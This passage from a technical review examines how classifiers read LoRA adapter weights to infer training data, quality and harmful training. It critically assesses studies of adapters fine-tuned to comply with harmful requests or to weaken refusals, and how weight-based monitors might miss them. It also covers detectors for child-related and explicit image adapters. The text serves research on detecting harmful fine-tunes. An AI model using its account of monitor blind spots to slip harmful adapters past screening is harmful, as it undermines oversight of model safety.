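| GL-net | 89.53 | 69.84 | 47.77 |
| Best network with raw factors | 60.66 | 50.41 | 51.78 |

W2T and GL-net are practically tied on people. Their scores differ by an average of 0.11 points over five runs, and Han and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

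On birds, W2T is almost four points ahead. Han and colleagues credit its Transformer with making better use of the training data. Tuning may also have contributed, since GL-net ran with one equivariant layer and the same training settings as the other baselines, while W2T had its own schedule with a separate warm-up stage. Both scores may depend partly on recognising species. The photos show 200 species and were split by photo, so the same species can appear in both the training and test sets. A network that recognises a woodpecker can then predict the usual attributes of woodpeckers without detecting them in the weights.

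AUROC can also be high for a classifier that ranks adapters well but rarely finds the right cut-off. Another measure, F1, is high only if the classifier finds most adapters with an attribute and raises few false alarms. When every attribute counted equally, W2T's F1 was 50.4 out of 100 on faces, 18.3 on birds and 5.7 on emotions. Pooling all the labels, which gives common attributes more weight, raised it to 75.0, 43.2 and 24.8. W2T therefore did considerably worse with rare attributes than with common ones, even on faces.

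GL-net scored no better than chance on the emotion adapters, which were trained on the language model Llama 3.2 3B. Each adapter trained on a single text for one to four epochs, with one training step per epoch, whereas the image adapters trained for 100 steps or more. After so few steps, the update still depends heavily on the random starting matrix V₀, and invariance to GL(r) does not remove that dependence.

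Han and colleagues' search test on four language tasks, described earlier, fits this explanation. W2T searched for the closest match to adapters trained on 1 to 256 examples. The match was for the same task 38% of the time for adapters trained on one example, 63% for eight and 71% for 256, compared with about 25% by chance. However, more examples also meant more training steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

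Han and colleagues also report that W2T's accuracy on some attributes is close to or above that of systems that recognise attributes in photos. For wearing a necklace, W2T scored 96.4% and the best photo system 89.0%. They warn that this is not a direct comparison. One reason is that each adapter's label is the majority over 21 photos, and few people wear a necklace in most of their photos, so always answering "no" would be right for most people. The result for sex is more informative because neither answer is rare. W2T scored 98.0% on it, and the best photo system 98.8%.

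### When the answer is in the prompt

Duszenko and Bielak trained 100,000 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with identical settings. Each learned one of 264 specific concepts, such as a breed of dog, from 4 to 15 images. The classifier predicted which of ten broad categories the concept belonged to, so chance accuracy was 10%.

An MLP on flattened raw factors failed in Putterman and colleagues' experiments, but in a separate experiment on rank-1 adapters it reached 15.6% with a collection of 1,000 adapters, 65.8% with 10,000 and 93.3% with 50,000. At rank 1, the only ambiguity is one scale factor per adapted matrix, much less than at rank 4 or 32. With enough examples, the network seems to have learned to handle that ambiguity.

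The choice of layer mattered more than the amount of data. With just 1,000 adapters, a classifier given the factors from a single layer reached 97.0%. The best layers were all cross-attention layers, where the image generator takes in the text prompt. Most self-attention layers, which process only the image, gave results near chance, and a few reached about 60%.

Duszenko and Bielak conclude that the cross-attention layers contain most of what is specific to a training set. But the classifier may have learned to detect the category's name in the training prompts rather than anything about the pictures, which would be a simpler explanation for much of this result. Every prompt was "a photo of sks" followed by the name of the broad category, so all the dog adapters trained with the word "dog". The value matrix in a cross-attention layer takes the prompt as its input, so each row of its gradient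 is a combination of the vectors for the prompt's words, and the category's name directly affects the update.

Training with the same neutral prompt for every category would test this. Putterman and colleagues used a single prompt for their Imagenette adapters, and the random prompts for their celebrity adapters did not depend on the person, so neither result has this problem.

Another of Duszenko and Bielak's results is hard to believe. With 50,000 adapters, they report 93.2% accuracy from five statistics of the whole file (mean, standard deviation, median, minimum and maximum). The same kinds of statistics computed separately for every factor gave only 63.7%, even though they determine all of the whole-file statistics except the median. At all three collection sizes, the whole-file statistics scored within about one point of the full flattened weights. A bug that gave the classifier the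 full weights instead of the five statistics would explain these results better than the statistics being enough to identify dogs.

### Attributes as directions

Dravid and colleagues released about 65,000 rank-1 adapters in 2024, each trained to make an image generator reproduce one synthetic face. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the adapters' weights vary most. Combining these directions at random gave adapters for new faces. Moving an adapter along a suitable line in the space of these combinations changed one attribute, such as age or hair. They could also search this space for an adapter that reproduced the face in a given picture.

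Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, investigated what a more elaborate representation adds. They trained an autoencoder on 8,192 of the adapters. This network converts an adapter into a list of numbers, called its latent, and reconstructs the adapter from that list. They tried each operation on both the latents and the raw weights.

To find the direction for an attribute, they fitted a vector w that minimizes

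‖Zw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

Each row of Z is one adapter, as a latent or as raw weights, and y contains the labels (1 for a bald face, 0 otherwise). Both are centred by subtracting their averages. The second term keeps w from becoming large, which matters because each latent has about 80,000 numbers and there are only 5,734 training adapters. An adapter's score for baldness is its dot product with w, and adding a positive multiple of w to the adapter should make the face balder.

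The edits worked in both spaces. Even for baldness, which only 2.5% of the faces have, the hairline receded smoothly while the rest of the face stayed much the same. Sex and glasses had the highest AUROC on held-out adapters and also gave the cleanest edits. Oval face shape had a much lower AUROC, and its edit was barely visible. So a linear edit tends to work better on attributes that a linear score predicts well. The edits are stronger evidence than a classifier's score alone, because they show that the direction affects the attribute in the generated face.

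Because of the symmetry, negating both factors of a rank-1 adapter leaves the update unchanged but reverses the sign of any linear score computed from the raw factors. If the signs varied at random from one adapter to the next, such a score would contain no information. The success of linear directions on raw weights therefore suggests that the signs are consistent across the collection, perhaps because the adapters started from the same random factors. The same directions would probably fail on adapters from unrelated sources, whose signs would not be consistent in this way.

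The autoencoder's main advantage was robustness to noise; it did not make attributes noticeably easier to edit. When Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to the latents, the faces became distorted but remained faces, whereas comparable noise in the raw weights eventually turned the images into texture. They also extended the autoencoder to hold rank-1 and rank-2 adapters in the same latent space.

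Their results also show that these adapters differ in many ways beyond the few attributes that are easy to find, which qualifies the idea that they occupy a space with few dimensions. In the latent space, the first principal component accounted for only 3.1% of the variation, and the first 256 together accounted for 40.9%.

The 64,974 adapters represent 9,256 people, typically with about six adapters each, and were split into training and test sets by adapter rather than by person. If a person has six adapters and one is in the test set, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of the other five is in the training set, because the training set contains about 9% of the collection. Some of the held-out AUROC may therefore come from recognising people, as Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge. This objection applies less to the edits, because making a face bald requires more than knowing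 whose face it is.

### Privacy

Anyone who publishes an adapter also reveals some information about its training data. If the adapter was trained on a face, its weights reveal little more than a user could learn by loading it and generating a picture. But a weight reader can process thousands of files with little computation. Han and colleagues mention large-scale profiling of other people's adapters as a risk, and recommend using the predictions as aids to analysis rather than as definitive judgements.

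The generated pictures do not directly show how many images were used for training. Putterman and colleagues point out that developers may want to keep this number private, and that knowing it could help attackers find out whether a particular example was in the training data (membership inference) or reconstruct the examples themselves (model inversion). They do not test whether knowing the dataset size makes either attack more successful.

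A publisher cannot remove these traces by reparameterizing the factors, since GL-net and W2T are designed to produce the same output for every equivalent file. Publishing only the sum of the update and the base model's weights does not help either if the base model is public, because anyone can subtract the base weights to recover the update.

The weak results for text are little reassurance to someone with private documents. The emotion adapters had trained for at most four steps, and the ARC adapters' training sets differed only in which exam questions they contained. Neither experiment tested anything like an adapter trained for thousands of steps on one company's correspondence, which could reveal much more.

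## Can a fine-tune's quality be predicted without running it?

Metanetworks predict test scores far better than they identify training text. On the 2,000 language adapters whose question sources were hard to tell apart, GL-net predicted exam accuracy with an R² of 0.987. But a network given only singular values did almost as well, so much of the signal may be how far training moved each adapter from the base model.

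### Three scores

Putterman and colleagues predicted a CLIP score for the celebrity adapters, and validation loss and exam accuracy for the language adapters.

The CLIP score measures how well an adapted generator's pictures fit 33 prompts. Thirty of these, such as "toy cars" and "a volcano", come from a general list and have nothing to do with celebrities. The other three are worded like the training prompts, for example "A celebrity in a park". None of the 33 tests whether the face looks like the right person. The score therefore mostly measures whether the generator can still draw ordinary things after training on 21 photos of one face, and we expect heavy training to lower it.

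Validation loss is the model's error on a fixed set of exam questions excluded from every adapter's training data. ARC-C accuracy is the share of correct answers on the test set of ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC questions.

| Input or network | CLIP score, R² | CLIP score, test error | Validation loss, R² | ARC-C accuracy, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.333 | 0.988 | 0.113 | 0.107 |
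| Aligned factors | 0.856 | 0.175 | 0.821 | 0.965 |
| Singular values | 0.863 | 0.148 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Multiplied-out updates | 0.871 | 0.169 | 0.987 | 0.981 |
| GL-net | 0.884 | 0.111 | 0.998 | 0.987 |

The test error is the mean squared error on normalized scores, so always guessing the mean would give about 1. The MLP with raw factors did no better than that, yet its R² is 0.333, which would normally mean its error was a third lower than that of guessing the mean. The two figures are compatible if this R² is a squared correlation, which isn't affected by errors in scale. Predictions that have a correlation of 0.58 with the true scores but vary about 14% more widely would give both figures. Such predictions are plausible for a network that had nearly memorised its training adapters, on which its error was only 0.047.

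Putterman and colleagues also report Kendall's τ for the CLIP predictions. GL-net's τ was 0.695, which means it ranked about 85% of adapter pairs correctly, compared with 83% for predictions from singular values and 61% for predictions from raw factors.

GL-net's test error in predicting CLIP scores was a quarter lower than that of a predictor using singular values, so the directions of an update seem to contain information about image quality that the singular values lack. For the language adapters, the directions added very little. The singular-value predictor was marginally better at predicting validation loss, and GL-net was ahead by 0.004 at predicting ARC-C accuracy.

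### Quality or amount of training?

The learning rates in the language collection ranged from 0.00001 to 0.001. The adapters trained for two to four epochs with batches of 32 to 128 questions, so the number of steps on the same data could differ by a factor of eight. The learning rate times the number of steps, a rough measure of how far training can move the weights, could therefore differ by a factor of 800. For the celebrity adapters, this product varied by a factor of 60.

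Singular values are well suited to detecting a learning rate that was too low. After one step of gradient descent, every singular value of the update is proportional to the learning rate. The relationship is less exact in longer runs, but an adapter trained with a tiny learning rate will still usually have a small update and behave much like the base model.

Singular values predicted an adapter's validation loss almost perfectly, even though they barely helped to identify its question sources. The choice of sources must therefore have had little effect on the loss, except through the amount of training. That makes sense, because every adapter was trained on Mercury, by far the largest source, and all of them were tested on the same validation questions.

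Putterman and colleagues attribute the failure of raw factors on CLIP scores to the GL(r) symmetry, but there may be a simpler reason. U starts at zero and grows during training, so the sum of its squared entries should be a good indicator of how much training took place, even though reparameterization can change it. To compute this sum, an MLP has to learn from a few thousand examples at most to square and add a very long list of numbers with unpredictable signs. A network given only the norm of each stored U might do quite well without respecting the symmetry.

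Several controls could separate quality from training strength:

- **Norm only.** Predict the score from the norm of each update. If this matches GL-net, the directions add nothing.
- **Settings only.** Predict the score from the learning rate, the number of steps and the other settings, without any weights. A metanetwork that beats this baseline has learned something that the training log does not contain, such as a run that failed when most runs with the same settings succeeded.
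- **Fixed settings.** Train every adapter with the same settings on different data, and predict the differences that remain.

Rescaling every update to norm 1 would be a weaker control, because the learning rate may also affect how evenly an update's strength is spread over its components.

Neither Putterman and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report any of these controls for quality scores. The comparison with singular values comes closest, since a network can compute the norm from them, but it can also compute their spread. The Imagenette adapters had fixed settings, so their CLIP scores would have provided the third control, but the preprint doesn't report them. It mentions training networks to predict the celebrity adapters' hyperparameters but omits the results, which would have shown directly how well the learning rate can be predicted from the weights.

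Anyone who trained the whole collection already has the training settings and could plot accuracy against learning rate. A weight reader is more useful for adapter files without a training log, although the relation between update size and quality may differ for them.

### Accuracy on ARC-Easy

The influence of training settings is even clearer in the collection that Han and colleagues used to test W2T. They trained 10,000 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, all on the full training set of ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, and varied only the settings and the random numbers. The learning rate varied by a factor of 60, the number of epochs from one to four, and dropout (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero) from 0 to 10%. All differences in accuracy therefore come from the settings and chance, so the test cannot show whether a network recognises an adapter that learned from better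 data.

| Network | Mean absolute error (points) | Root mean squared error (points) | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, raw factors | 1.29 | 3.31 | 0.719 | 0.716 |
| Convolutional network, raw factors | 0.89 | 2.04 | 0.895 | 0.754 |
| Vision Transformer, raw factors | 0.77 | 1.76 | 0.922 | 0.713 |
| GL-net | 0.43 | 1.90 | 0.928 | 0.942 |
| W2T | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.990 | 0.954 |

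Pearson correlation measures how closely predictions and true accuracies follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rankings. W2T was best on every measure, but its lead over GL-net varied a lot. Its mean absolute error was 0.32 points against GL-net's 0.43, and the two methods ranked the adapters about equally well. The large gap was in root mean squared error, which gives big mistakes more weight, so GL-net must have been badly wrong about a few adapters.

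Those few adapters may also account for much of the difference in Pearson correlation. The errors and correlations imply that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 points, yet even the MLP with raw factors was off by only 1.29 points on average. This is consistent with most adapters scoring nearly the same and a few scoring far lower. If so, predicting accuracy would mostly mean identifying the failed runs.

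The networks with raw factors also did much better here than on faces. This is not surprising if accuracy depends mostly on the amount of training, since a network can roughly estimate the size of an update without handling the GL(r) symmetry correctly.

### Finding adapters for a task

Han and colleagues used the same encoder for their search test on four other language tasks. After training it to predict ARC-Easy accuracy, they froze it and used it to embed a pool of 1,296 adapters, each trained on the full data for one of the four tasks. The queries were adapters trained on at most 256 examples.

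They scored the rankings with NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which counts the adapters for the query's task among the first ten results, with more weight for higher places, and divides by the best possible total. The table shows it as a percentage. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and MBPP contains short programming problems.

| Method | ARC-C | BoolQ | GSM8K | MBPP | Average |
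|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2T | 99.14 | 50.76 | 24.97 | 87.96 | 65.71 |
| GL-net | 77.84 | 0.00 | 16.65 | 81.39 | 43.97 |
| Cosine similarity of raw weights | 39.90 | 45.17 | 33.41 | 24.42 | 35.73 |
| MLP, raw factors | 35.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 75.65 | 27.82 |

The averages are more informative than the separate columns. Any method that ignores the query's task averages 25, whatever mix of adapters it returns. For example, a method that always returned MBPP adapters would score 100 on MBPP and 0 on everything else. The MLP's 75.65 on MBPP therefore mostly reflects a bias toward returning MBPP adapters. The convolutional network and the vision Transformer averaged 24.54 and 25.33, which is about chance. W2T clearly distinguishes tasks, except for GSM8K, where it scored at chance and raw cosine similarity did better.

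GL-net's zero on BoolQ is odder than a chance result because it means that no BoolQ adapter appeared in the top ten for any BoolQ query. Something must have made adapters for other tasks look more similar, and the amount of training is a good candidate. The queries had trained on few examples (the average of 65.71 matches the figure Han and colleagues give for 64 examples), so they had taken few steps. The full training sets of BoolQ and GSM8K have roughly 9,400 and 7,500 examples, against about 1,100 for ARC-C and a few hundred for MBPP. The pool's adapters for ARC-C and MBPP, the two tasks on which W2T and GL-net did best, had therefore also taken relatively few steps.

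Training strength cannot be the whole explanation. If the embeddings captured only training strength, a method's scores on ARC-C and MBPP could total at most about 100, but GL-net's total 159. W2T's near-perfect ARC-C score may also reflect how similar ARC-C is to ARC-Easy. The team could have removed the effect of training length by giving the queries and the pool the same number of training steps. Running the search with an untrained encoder would also show how much the accuracy task had contributed.

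### Choosing an adapter for each query

A related problem, called routing, is to choose an adapter for each question a user asks. Some routing methods use nothing but the adapters' weights and the base model's internal representation x of the question. For each adapted matrix, Arrow, a method from 2024, keeps only the leading input direction v₁ and prefers the adapter whose direction matches x best. *SpectR* (2025) keeps all r directions. According to *SEQR*, its score is

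√((σ₁v₁ᵀx)² + … + (σᵣvᵣᵀx)²)

Because the output directions are perpendicular unit vectors, this score equals the length of ΔWx, the adapter's response to the question. It is the same for every equivalent file and needs no training. But doubling an update doubles its score for every question, so an adapter may be chosen too often merely because training made its update larger.

SpectR routes more accurately than Arrow but needs r times as many multiplications. For 1,000 adapters of rank 8 and an x with 4,096 entries, that is about 33 million per adapted matrix instead of 4.1 million. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025) uses Arrow to make a shortlist and SpectR to choose from it. With a shortlist of 20, the two steps together need about 4.8 million multiplications per matrix.

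In *LoRAWeaver*, D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction of an adapter's response matters more than its length. They run about 20 examples from each adapter's training data through the base model, average the representations, and record the direction of the adapter's response to that average. For each new question, they select the three adapters whose responses point closest to their own recorded directions, choosing separately for each adapted matrix.

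D Souza and colleagues tested this on 48 adapters for LLaMA-2-7B, each trained on a different language task. Their method averaged 50.2 across task scores, compared with 48.2 for SpectR and 58.2 for the adapter trained on the task. On the 13-billion-weight model, the gap between the two routing methods was much larger, 56.9 to 46.7. When they scored adapters by the length of the response instead of its direction, their method lost 13.3 points on the smaller model. SpectR also uses length but was only 2.0 points behind the direction-based version, so that loss must partly depend on how they applied the length score. Their method also needs examples of the training data, which people who publish adapters often don't provide.

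In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) go back to running the adapters. For each of a set of common tasks, they test the whole pool on a few validation examples, drop the worst adapters, and repeat with more examples until one is left. This takes less than half the computation of testing every adapter in full. A text encoder then matches each incoming question to the most similar tasks, and the model combines the adapters selected for those tasks.

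On a benchmark with the same number of adapters, this method reached 101.2% of the score of the adapters trained for each task. It also remained competitive when Dhasade and colleagues replaced the 48 adapters with more than 1,500 public ones. It doesn't require the training data or an assumption about how update size relates to quality, but every new adapter has to run on at least a few examples from each task.

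## Can harmful training be recognised from the weights?

Recognising a harmful adapter is harder than predicting a test score, where the amount of training is a strong clue. Two adapters can be trained for the same time and have updates of the same size, even though one makes the model more polite and the other makes it answer requests it should refuse. The most detailed attempt to tell such adapters apart used 38 adapters, and its best-controlled comparison had only five in the test set.

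### Paul's 38 adapters

Paul (2026) pre-registered the hypotheses and success criteria for *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, fixing them before making the main set of adapters. The rank-8 adapters change the query and value matrices in all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta.

| Category | Adapters | How they were made |
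|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers, varied seeds |
| Inverted harmlessness | 8 | Preference optimization towards the more harmful answer, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Inverted helpfulness | 6 | Preference optimization towards the less helpful answer, 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Refusal steering | 6 | Built from activations without training, varied strengths |
| Sycophancy steering | 4 | Built the same way, kept for testing |
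| Older adapters | 4 | Left over from a pilot study |

The training data came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people compared pairs of answers, for helpfulness in one part and for harmlessness in another. The healthy adapters learned by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred answers. The two inverted groups learned by direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of one answer in each pair relative to the other. Paul swapped the labels, so the model learned to favour the worse answer. The two inverted groups used the same settings, random seed and number of training examples (200), and differ only in which part of HH-RLHF the examples came from.

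Paul computed three kinds of spectral features for every adapted matrix:

- Magnitude features, such as the norm and the largest singular values.
- Shape features, such as the entropy and the stable rank, ‖ΔW‖²/σ₁², which is 5/4 = 1.25 for an update with singular values 2 and 1.
- Direction features, which are the cosine similarities between the leading output directions of the update and those of an average healthy adapter.

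A logistic regression classifier, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, was then trained on 70% of the adapters and tested on the other 30%. Each adapter has 56 matrices, which give several hundred features, but there are at most a few dozen training adapters. With so many features and so few adapters, a classifier can nearly always fit the training data perfectly, so only the test scores are informative.

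In testing, the classifier separated healthy adapters from all the others with a perfect AUC of 1.00. It also scored 1.00 when separating each of the six possible pairs of the healthy, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering groups.

### Harmful aim or training method?

The result of comparing healthy adapters with the rest is unlikely to be due to chance. The test set had 11 adapters, about three of them healthy. If there were three, a random ranking would have a 1 in 165 chance of putting them all on a given side of the other eight.

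However, all of the healthy adapters and none of the others were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. The direction features make this easy, because they measure similarity to the average supervised adapter, and DPO would probably reduce this similarity whatever the answers taught. The classifier could also have relied on the seed, since the healthy adapters had varied seeds, while the DPO adapters all had seed 42 and so presumably started from the same random factors. This should matter less for output directions, which depend less on the random start than input directions do.

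Two more groups would have separated the aim of the training from its method: DPO adapters trained with the preferences in the correct order, and supervised adapters trained on harmful answers. If the classifier labelled the first group healthy and the second harmful, it would have to be detecting something about the aim.

The comparison between inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness avoids this problem, because both groups share a method, a seed and all settings. But its test set had only five adapters. If the split kept the proportions, three were from the harmlessness group and two from the helpfulness group, and a random ranking would separate the groups perfectly one time in ten.

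Paul also repeated this comparison with features from only one type of matrix at a time. Query features gave an AUC of 0.50 and value features 0.83, and Paul concludes that query matrices show that something changed while value matrices show what changed. With three adapters in one group and two in the other, there are only six pairs to rank. An AUC of 0.50 means three correct pairs, 0.83 means five and 1.00 means six, so Paul's conclusion rests on a difference of two pairs.

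In the pilot study, four harmlessness and two helpfulness adapters took turns as the single test case, and query features gave an AUC of 0.00. A classifier that learned nothing would get the same result, so the score is not necessarily a sign, as Paul interprets it, that these features encode the amount of training. When a harmlessness adapter is left out, three of the remaining five are harmlessness adapters, so a classifier that ignores the weights gives the missing one a 3/5 probability of being a harmlessness adapter. When a helpfulness adapter is left out, that probability is 4/5. Every harmlessness adapter therefore ranks below every helpfulness adapter, which makes the AUC exactly zero.

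Better evidence comes from a principal component analysis of the full updates, which does not use the labels. Among the DPO adapters, the first component accounted for 20.6% of the variation, separated the two groups perfectly, and had almost no correlation with the number of training steps (−0.06). The second component correlated with the number of steps (0.59). The method section describes this analysis with 14 adapters and the results section with 18, a difference that matches the four older adapters. If 14 adapters were independent, a random ordering would separate groups of eight and six about once in 1,500 tries.

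The adapters within each group are not independent, because they trained on the same 200 examples from the same seed and differ mainly in how long they trained. At eight examples per step, 50 steps go through the data twice and 2,000 steps go through it 80 times. The longer runs therefore began much like the shorter ones, and Paul does not say whether the shorter ones are snapshots of a longer run. The eight harmlessness adapters cover only six step counts, so some trained for the same number of steps and could be near copies of each other. Near copies could easily end up in both the training and test sets.

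The 14 adapters are thus closer to two training runs than to 14. The analysis shows that two runs with the same seed but different data moved the weights in different directions, though the inverted preferences may not be the cause. The harmlessness data contain many conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the helpfulness data contain ordinary requests, so the two runs also differ in topic. A stronger test would draw many sets of 200 examples, train on each with a new seed, and hold out whole sets for testing.

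### Training for harm and training against it

DPO adapters with normal preferences would have tested the features in another way. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the favoured and the rejected answer. At the start of training, the DPO gradient for a pair is

−(β/2)(g⁺ − g⁻)

where β is a constant. Swapping the two answers only reverses the sign. After one step from the same random start, an adapter trained to prefer harmless answers therefore has some update ΔW, and an adapter trained to prefer harmful answers has −ΔW.

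Paul's features can hardly distinguish these two updates, because both have the same singular values and, apart from their arbitrary signs, the same output directions. Telling the updates apart requires the input and output directions together, but the direction features leave out the input directions.

The two runs stop being exact mirror images after the first step, so the features may distinguish them later in training. The study has no DPO adapters trained on normal preferences, so it cannot show whether the features do this.

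GL-net and W2T use the input and output sides of an update together, so they don't have this limitation and would be natural candidates for detecting harmful training. But neither paper tests its network on adapters trained for harm, and there appears to be no other published test.

### Does the score predict harmful answers?

Paul also ran the adapters on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and judged the answers with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 1B. The inverted-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of the instructions on average, and the healthy adapters with 11.2%. The difference exceeded the ten points Paul had set in advance as the criterion for success. GPT-4o, used as a second judge on a sample of the prompts, also found more harm in the inverted-harmlessness adapters' answers, with a difference of 11.3 points.

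The inverted-helpfulness adapters complied with 15.3% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests, only 4.1 points more than the healthy ones. The classifier still separated these adapters perfectly from healthy ones too. A high classifier score therefore doesn't mean that an adapter is dangerous in the sense HEx-PHI measures. These adapters may be worse in other ways, since HEx-PHI doesn't measure unhelpful answers.

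Across the 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance. The scores were almost binary, with nearly all the healthy adapters at about 0.001 and nearly all the DPO adapters at about 0.999. A binary label for DPO training would have a rank correlation of 0.85 with compliance if every DPO adapter complied more often than every healthy one. Detecting the training method could therefore explain the 0.72, since the DPO adapters complied more often on average. Paul likewise notes that the correlation mostly reflects the boundary between the two groups. The classifier's test set had only 11 adapters, so many of the 24 scores must come from adapters it had trained on.

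Within the inverted-harmlessness group, compliance rose with training and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The rank correlation between step count and compliance was 0.986 across the six step counts, the value for a perfect order with one tie. The update's norm predicted compliance about equally well (0.99), but the norm also rises with the number of steps, so it is again a measure of how much an adapter trained.

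The norm is useful here only to someone who already knows the adapter was trained for harm. In the pilot, an adapter trained for 600 DPO steps had changed in behaviour more than any adapter with fewer steps, but the average norm and shape of its updates were within 4% of the healthy average. Paul suggests detecting the kind of training first and then using the norm to estimate its severity. The evidence for the second step comes from one group of eight related adapters on one base model.

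### The reversal on steering adapters

Paul made the steering adapters from steering vectors instead of training them. A steering vector is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Paul calculated these vectors for each layer from the difference between the activations for two contrasting kinds of prompt, then wrote them into LoRA factors at various strengths. Six adapters were meant to weaken refusals and four to make the model more sycophantic, meaning more eager to agree with the user.

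A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter (AUC 0.00). The result was the same for the sycophancy group. Paul concludes that the two methods change the weights in opposite directions relative to the healthy average, and that a monitor trained on DPO adapters would classify steering adapters as safe.

Neither conclusion follows from the ranking alone. If the classifier gave every DPO adapter 0.999 and every steering adapter 0.99, the AUC would be 0.00, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all. The steering adapters could also lie in the same direction as the DPO adapters, but less far along it. To know whether a monitor would miss the steering adapters, we would have to compare their scores with those of the healthy adapters.

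A simpler explanation is that the steering adapters were unlike anything in the training data. Each of their updates had essentially one component, whereas training with gradient descent spread the updates over several. A linear classifier still assigns a score to such an input, but its training gives no reason to trust that score. When Paul included refusal-steering adapters in the training data, the classifier separated them perfectly from both healthy and DPO adapters.

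The steering adapters also didn't work, as the model produced repetitive, incoherent text at every strength. Llama Guard classified almost all of it as unsafe, while GPT-4o rated none of 300 responses harmful. So the weight-based classifier did not miss any working harmful adapters in this test. Still, the result is a good reason not to trust a detector on adapters made by a method it hasn't seen.

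### Screening image adapters by age

Generating images to check whether an adapter produces child sexual abuse material is ethically problematic and may itself be illegal, which is a strong reason to examine the weights instead. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tests a detector that needs neither generated images nor the uploader's description.

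The researchers did not train or handle any abusive adapters, and instead used the apparent age of people in harmless synthetic pictures as a substitute. They trained 300 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on faces of children, youths or adults, and chose the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random for each adapter.

The detector uses the leading output direction u₁ of each update. Joining these directions from the value matrices of 16 cross-attention blocks gives 12,480 numbers per adapter. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, distinguished the three age groups with an average AUROC of 0.993.

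The choice of output directions fits the earlier calculation for the first training step, where the data determined the output direction and the random initialisation determined the input direction. The researchers compared several inputs on a larger collection of 957 adapters with seven kinds of subject, including ages, birds and textures.

| Input, for each adapted matrix | AUROC, seven kinds of subject |
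|---|---|
| Three leading output directions | 0.985 |
| Leading output direction u₁ | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values | 0.959 |
| Norm | 0.850 |
| Leading input direction v₁ | 0.822 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that the direction of the update identifies the subject and its magnitude does not. Singular values contain no directions, but they scored only two points below u₁ with about a hundredth as many numbers. Even the norms scored far above chance. All these adapters trained for 100 epochs, so if some subjects had more pictures per adapter, their adapters trained for more steps, and the singular values could reflect that.

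The directions are less open to this objection. A classifier with u₁ as input could not predict an adapter's rank, learning rate or optimizer better than chance (AUROC 0.51, 0.55 and 0.43). Training the adapters on random captions instead of real ones barely changed the AUROC (1.00 against 0.99), so the classifier did not depend on the words in the prompts. Such dependence was a possible explanation for Duszenko and Bielak's results from cross-attention layers.

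Most adapters on a public site have nothing to do with children, so even a low false-alarm rate would wrongly flag many of them. The researchers applied the age detector to 627 adapters for birds, scenes and other content in which people were not the subject. It gave none of them a probability above 0.7 for any age group. Its highest probability averaged 0.367, slightly above the 0.333 expected from guessing among three groups. It also gave no confident answer for any of 100 adapters trained on people without age labels.

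There were no false alarms in 627 cases, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the 63,288 adapters whose descriptions the same study collected would produce around 300 false alarms. Human reviewers could handle that many, if the uploads resemble the test adapters.

A larger problem is that all the detector's positive examples are harmless. It detects adapters trained on images of children, so an adapter made from ordinary family photos would count as a correct detection. An adapter is abusive when it combines children with sexual content, which the study could not test. Reviewers could use the detector to decide which files to examine first, but they cannot identify the criminal ones from the age score alone.

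The study tested whether the score follows the amount of child content by applying the detector to 270 adapters trained on mixtures of adult and child faces. The detector's own training had included no adapters of this kind. The probability it assigned to "child" rose with the share of children's faces in the adapter's training data, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

As with Paul's features, u₁ does not show the sign of an update. The study proves that multiplying an update by any nonzero number, including −1, leaves u₁ unchanged apart from its arbitrary sign. An adapter that suppresses a subject could therefore look like one that produces it.

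Methods that flagged unusual adapters without using labels worked well for textures (0.96) and scenes (0.92) but were at chance for age (0.49). Detecting harmful training therefore still requires someone to choose a harmless substitute for the harmful content and train a labelled collection of adapters, with a separate detector for each base model. The labelled approach also worked on two newer image generators, SDXL (0.987 for age) and FLUX.1-schnell (0.978).

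### A toy set of explicit adapters

Duszenko and Bielak had earlier trained a small collection of 160 rank-1 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, each on five pictures. Half were trained on sexually explicit anime and manga pictures, and half on neutral subjects from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

A classifier given the raw factors of a single layer was 98.1% accurate, averaging 0.6 mistakes per run over ten runs on a test set of 32 adapters. It missed 3.1% of the explicit adapters and raised about one false alarm in 160 neutral cases. Accuracy with summary statistics was only 60% to 67%.

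The explicit pictures are drawings and the neutral ones are photographs, so a classifier could reach the same score by detecting drawings. Such a classifier might flag every harmless manga adapter on a public site. Harmless drawings in the same style would be a much better comparison group, and we can learn little from the near absence of false alarms until someone tests the classifier on adapters trained on such drawings. Duszenko and Bielak also chose the best of many layers by its performance in evaluation, which makes the score somewhat too high.

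### Emergent misalignment

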